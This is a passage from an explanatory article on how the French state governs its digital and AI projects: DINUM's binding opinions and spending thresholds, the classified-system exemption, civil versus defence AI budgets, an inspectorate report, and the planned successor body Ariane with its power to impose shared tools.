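A ministry also needs DINUM's agreement before it launches a large project. Article 3 of a decree of 25 October 2019 requires an *avis conforme*, an opinion that the ministry must follow. The ministry submits the project to DINUM, which consults ANSSI about cybersecurity and the budget directorate about whether the state can afford it, then issues its opinion. DINUM gives about twenty of these opinions a year and publishes them.

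DINUM examines the project's organisation, its design and how the ministry plans to buy, but not the choice of supplier. It does this before the ministry opens the competition, so nobody yet knows who will bid. DINUM can therefore object to a badly designed plan for an AI assistant, but it can't use this power to choose or exclude Mistral.

The government recently raised the threshold for these opinions from €9 million to €15 million. According to Schaer, costs had risen, and projects between the two amounts had not been the most troubled. The government also introduced a separate threshold of €2 million a year for software as a service (SaaS), which the supplier runs online and the customer uses by subscription. The hypothetical cases below show the effect.

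| Invented project | Opinion needed before | Opinion needed now |
|---|---|---|
| Custom system costing €12 million | Yes | No |
| Custom system costing €20 million | Yes | Yes |
| Subscription at €2.5 million a year for three years | No | Yes |
| Subscription at €0.5 million a year for three years | No | No |

The circular prefers subscriptions to custom development, yet a ministry can now spend €14 million on a custom system without DINUM's opinion but needs one for a subscription costing €7.5 million in total. This is because a subscription usually puts the ministry's data on somebody else's machines, a risk that has little to do with the price. At the hypothetical price of €200 a licence used earlier, an AI assistant would reach the threshold at 10,000 users.

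Most AI projects fall far below both thresholds. DINUM's AI commitments for 2023 to 2025 totalled €8.7 million, which is below the old threshold. DINUM and the ministries together committed €34.9 million in those three years, an average of about €250,000 for each of the roughly 140 products DINUM had counted. This average is crude, since some products must have started earlier or cost almost nothing. Still, an opinion that applies only from €2 million a year will rarely stop two ministries from building the same summariser.

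Ministries can also voluntarily ask for an opinion on a project below the threshold. In the most striking case Schaer described, the health ministry consulted DINUM about temporary hosting for the Health Data Hub, the national platform for health data. DINUM expressed many reservations, and a working group then took up the question. The government dropped the temporary arrangement and sped up the move to trusted hosting. So an opinion can change a project's direction, at least when the ministry is willing to listen and the subject is already politically sensitive.

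### Why the armed forces decide for themselves

None of this applies to classified systems. Latombe asked Schaer about the finance ministry, which he said had approached the American data analysis company Palantir to improve the running of Tracfin, the ministry's financial intelligence unit. She declined to comment because the 2019 decree leaves classified systems outside DINUM's remit. A different body, under the Prime Minister's secretariat for defence and national security, handles shared systems for classified information.

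Tracfin belongs to a civil ministry, so the exemption depends on the system, not on whether its users are military. DINUM's *Doctrine IA n°2* (2026), a set of rules on AI coding tools dated 3 December, excludes classified, operational and command systems, including any infrastructure that even partly serves a command system. But it covers systems marked *Diffusion Restreinte* (restricted distribution), a level of protection below classification.

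DINUM's remit therefore covers some of the armed forces ministry's systems but not others. Arcadia, the planned command system, is clearly outside it. A tool that the ministry's clerks use to summarise unclassified letters could fall within it, unless the tool shares machines with a command system. An AI platform that serves everyone from clerks to operations staff would be hard to divide, and the ministry has a good argument, under the rule on shared infrastructure, for keeping the whole platform outside DINUM's remit.

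The armed forces also have a shorter chain of command for AI. AMIAD answers directly to the minister, who can make a project a priority and find the money for it. In a civil ministry, the digital department competes for funds with the ministry's other work. DINUM has a broader view across ministries but doesn't control their budgets or purchases.

The two sides' principles are more alike than their institutions. Rondepierre's rule of buying what the market does well came a year before the circular and leads to much the same order of preference. AMIAD builds more because it needs more things that it can't buy.

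### Forty-five to one

The gap in funding looks enormous. DINUM committed €8.7 million to AI over three years, or €2.9 million a year on average. The defence AI strategy had €130 million in the 2024 budget alone:

130 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 45

The 45-to-1 ratio is calculated correctly, but it does not show that the state spent 45 times as much on military AI as on civil AI, or that Albert never had a chance.

The ratio changes considerably when civil buyers other than DINUM are included. Over the same three years, the other ministries committed €26.2 million and France Travail €18.7 million, according to IGAS.

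| Civil spending counted | Average per year, 2023–2025 | Defence budget for 2024 divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| DINUM alone | €2.9 million | 45 |
| DINUM and the ministries | €11.6 million | 11 |
| DINUM, the ministries and France Travail | €17.9 million | 7 |

Even the seven-to-one ratio compares unlike things, because the defence money covers far more than office assistants. The projects that Thierry discussed with AMIAD's technical deputy director include a command system and a robotic unit, and a military AI programme also has to pay for research, secure computing and work on sensor data. Albert and the Assistant IA have no equivalent of these. To use invented shares, if 5% of the defence budget had gone to general office tools, they would have received €6.5 million, a little over twice DINUM's yearly average. At 2%, they would have received slightly less than that average.

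The accounting differs too. A budget is permission to spend, whereas a commitment is money the administration has promised to somebody. The defence figure covers one year, while the civil figures are averages, which don't show any growth between 2023 and 2025. If DINUM's figure excludes the salaries of its permanent engineers, Albert cost more than that figure indicates.

DINUM's AI commitments came to about 5% of its yearly budget of €55 million. Combined with those of the ministries, they were equivalent to less than 0.3% of the €4.2 billion the state spends on digital technology each year. On these figures, generative AI was a small experiment for the civil administration before 2026.

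The €655 million announced in June would change the scale completely, but ministries can't yet see where it is in the budget. The 2027 budget bill, presented on 1 October, has no article on AI and does not clearly show the promised sum (Boero, 2026, *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*). Money from an investment programme such as France 2030 need not appear as a new line in each ministry's budget, so its absence does not prove that the government has dropped the promise. But it does make planning difficult, because a digital director deciding now whether to sign a three-year subscription needs to know who will pay in the second year.

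### What the three inspectorates found

In September 2025, the Prime Minister's office asked the finance, social affairs and administration inspectorates to study how much AI could raise productivity in French administrations. The inspectorates held more than 120 interviews and collected answers from ministries and from French economic services in thirteen countries. Their report appeared in the same month as Schaer's hearing, and several of its points explain why the rules have had less effect than their wording suggests.

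The inspectors found that French public funding for AI is fragmented and low compared with that of large companies. Each administration innovates with whatever budget and skills it has, without really pooling them with others. The inspectors partly blame governance. Digital departments still drive most of the work, while the directorates whose staff would use the tools are often not responsible for changing how those staff work.

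A hypothetical example shows how ministries can act sensibly and still build duplicate tools. Suppose ten ministries want a tool that summarises documents. Each can build its own for €300,000, or €3 million in total. A shared tool would cost €1 million to build and €50,000 per ministry to connect, or €1.5 million in total. But someone has to pay the first million, and each ministry would much rather connect to a finished tool than finance one for the other nine. DINUM is the natural candidate, though €1 million was a third of its average yearly AI spending. The ministries therefore build ten separate tools, each costing too little to require DINUM's opinion.

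The inspectors propose a funded, multi-year plan to gradually pool processors, hosting and other resources. They also want the bodies in charge of procurement, legal affairs and human resources across the state to provide common AI tools for those functions. For specialised work such as detecting fraud or matching people to job offers, they prefer to leave the initiative with the administration that knows the subject. This division is reasonable because summarising documents is much the same task in every ministry, while tax inspectors and job advisers need different software.

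The inspectors are less confident about costs, which are hard to forecast and mostly recur every year. MAREVA 2, the state's standard method for valuing digital projects, does not account for a tool's whole life cycle, its expansion to more users or its indirect costs, so it can make a prototype look like better value than it is. The inspectors ask DINUM to adapt the method and project leaders to assess full costs from the design stage.

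The benefits are also uncertain, even for the best-known success. The inspectors report that response times on Services Publics+ fell from 19 days to three, but in the release that introduced Albert, the fall was from seven days to three. The two figures may cover different periods or services. A ministry deciding whether to copy the tool should find out whether to expect a reduction of four days or sixteen, because the two would justify very different budgets.

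Under another proposal, DINUM and the state's procurement directorate would write standard contract clauses on AI suppliers' responsibilities, so that buyers keep control of their data and can move to another supplier. Ministries with small legal teams would benefit most, because they now negotiate these terms alone with companies that know the subject far better.

### The state as a software publisher

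The circular followed a year of discussions between ministries and what Numeum called a heated debate about "make or buy". DINUM writes the state's digital strategy, reviews other ministries' large projects and publishes its own software. Companies that sell videoconferencing, file sharing or AI assistants see a customer that has also become a competitor, one that doesn't need to make a profit and can easily reach a million users.

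Schaer began her defence with skills, arguing that an administration that can't write or read code can't judge what suppliers offer or replace one that fails. The state employs few developers. Most of its digital staff design systems, manage projects or support users, and contractors do between 50% and 80% of the work depending on the ministry, sometimes 90%. A 2023 circular treats a contractor share above 80% as unacceptable and requires ministries between 60% and 80% to bring project management back in-house. By this argument, DINUM's own products are worth something even when a commercial equivalent exists, because building them keeps engineers in the state who can recognise a reasonable price and a sound design.

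She also argued that shared open-source software spreads the cost. In the summer of 2024, DINUM and its German counterpart identified existing open-source components and divided the work, and they had a first version of Docs, a document editor, that autumn. Each country then integrated it into its own office tools. Tchap, the state's messaging service, uses an open protocol that other European administrations also use, and had more than 400,000 regular users in April 2026.

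In this account, DINUM still works with private companies. Outscale hosts Visio, and several telecoms companies help run the state's network. Schaer wanted full control of a few tools, including Tchap and Visio, because the government needs them in a crisis. For the rest of the office suite, she said DINUM was trying to stimulate a private market.

Schaer's case was weakest on cost. When she described DINUM's plan to move its 250 staff from Windows to Linux, Latombe said he had the impression that DINUM had not worked out the costs and was posturing. Other ministries had told the inquiry that such changes lose money at first and pay off only from the third or fourth year. Schaer replied that the project was still experimental, with about thirty machines in use, and that DINUM was keeping the entry cost down. That is a fair answer for thirty machines, but for a service that a million people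 use, the state would need to know what the in-house version costs per user, including salaries, and what a company would charge for the same thing. Without both figures, neither DINUM nor its critics can show that the other's approach wastes money.

Industry has won some of what it wanted. DINUM used to buy one file-sharing tool and distribute it to every ministry. Software companies objected that only one of them could win, and at the sector's request DINUM stopped. In March 2026 it announced that ministries could choose their own. Numeum welcomed the circular but still wanted the state to publish its purchase volumes, set targets for their growth, and clarify the future of La Suite. According to the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, the Business Software Alliance, which represents large American companies, disliked the new policy, and she was pleased that it did.

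The complaint has less force for AI assistants than for videoconferencing. DINUM wrote the interface of the Assistant IA but pays Mistral for the model and Outscale for the machines, so much of the money goes to private companies. The firms with the most reason to object are those that sell interfaces, which have become fairly easy to copy.

### What changes when DINUM becomes Ariane

In June 2026 the government replaced Schaer with Walter Arnaud as head of DINUM, which is responsible for the civil administration's digital strategy. Arnaud had been deputy to the director of defence industry at the DGA, the armed forces' procurement directorate, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Refonte au plus haut niveau de la DSI de l'Etat*.

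The decree of 26 November takes effect on 1 January 2027. Ariane will remain under the Prime Minister and take over DINUM's technical work, while a second directorate, for transformation and public services, takes over other parts of DINUM's job. Classified systems stay outside Ariane's remit. The most important change is a new power for Ariane's director, who will draw up a list of shared infrastructure and digital services that state services must use for the needs it covers. *Ariane succède à la DINUM et pourra imposer ses outils* (2026), an article by the IT services company SFEIR, describes this power and quotes the decree at length.

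A ministry that wants to keep its own tool will have to apply for an exemption and give reasons. The director can grant a temporary exemption if the shared tool does not meet the ministry's requirements for security, confidentiality or availability. The director can also ask the ministry for a plan to switch later.

Poor performance is not among these grounds for an exemption, although business performance is the first criterion in the February circular. If Ariane puts the Assistant IA on the list and the justice ministry finds that another product summarises judgments much better, that would be a good reason to choose the other product under the circular, but it would not justify an exemption. The ministry's best argument would be that summarising judgments is a separate need, which a general assistant does not cover. Much will therefore depend on how precisely the list defines each need.

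The new power has no minimum amount, so it covers projects too small for the opinions to reach. A ministry planning a €250,000 summariser would have to use the shared one if it were on the list. But the director will choose the tools, run many of them and decide on requests to opt out. Companies that complained about DINUM's double role will probably find this worse, and they have a point. An outside body could review refusals, or Ariane could publish each decision with its reasons, as DINUM already does with its opinions.

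The decree is also in tension with DINUM's move in March to let ministries choose their own file-sharing tool again. Schaer had told the inquiry in April that nobody intended to change the balance set by the circular. The list does not exist yet, so the two policies can still coexist if Ariane limits it to a few services such as messaging and identification and leaves the rest to the market.

There is also a practical limit on what Ariane can impose. In its December rules on coding tools, DINUM allows state developers to use commercial AI tools where no sensitive information is at risk, but only as a fallback. It considered a general ban but decided it would not work, because without an equivalent shared tool, developers would use commercial ones secretly. Some were already paying for them themselves. Others had extremely expensive business subscriptions that charged by the token, which may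 account for part of the bills that worried the government in October.

The rules therefore require administrations to buy and supervise these tools themselves, report on their use every six months, and avoid relying too heavily on one model or supplier. DINUM expects administrations to use commercial tools less as the state's shared offer improves. Ariane will be responsible for that offer from January, but the government has yet to clarify Ariane's budget.
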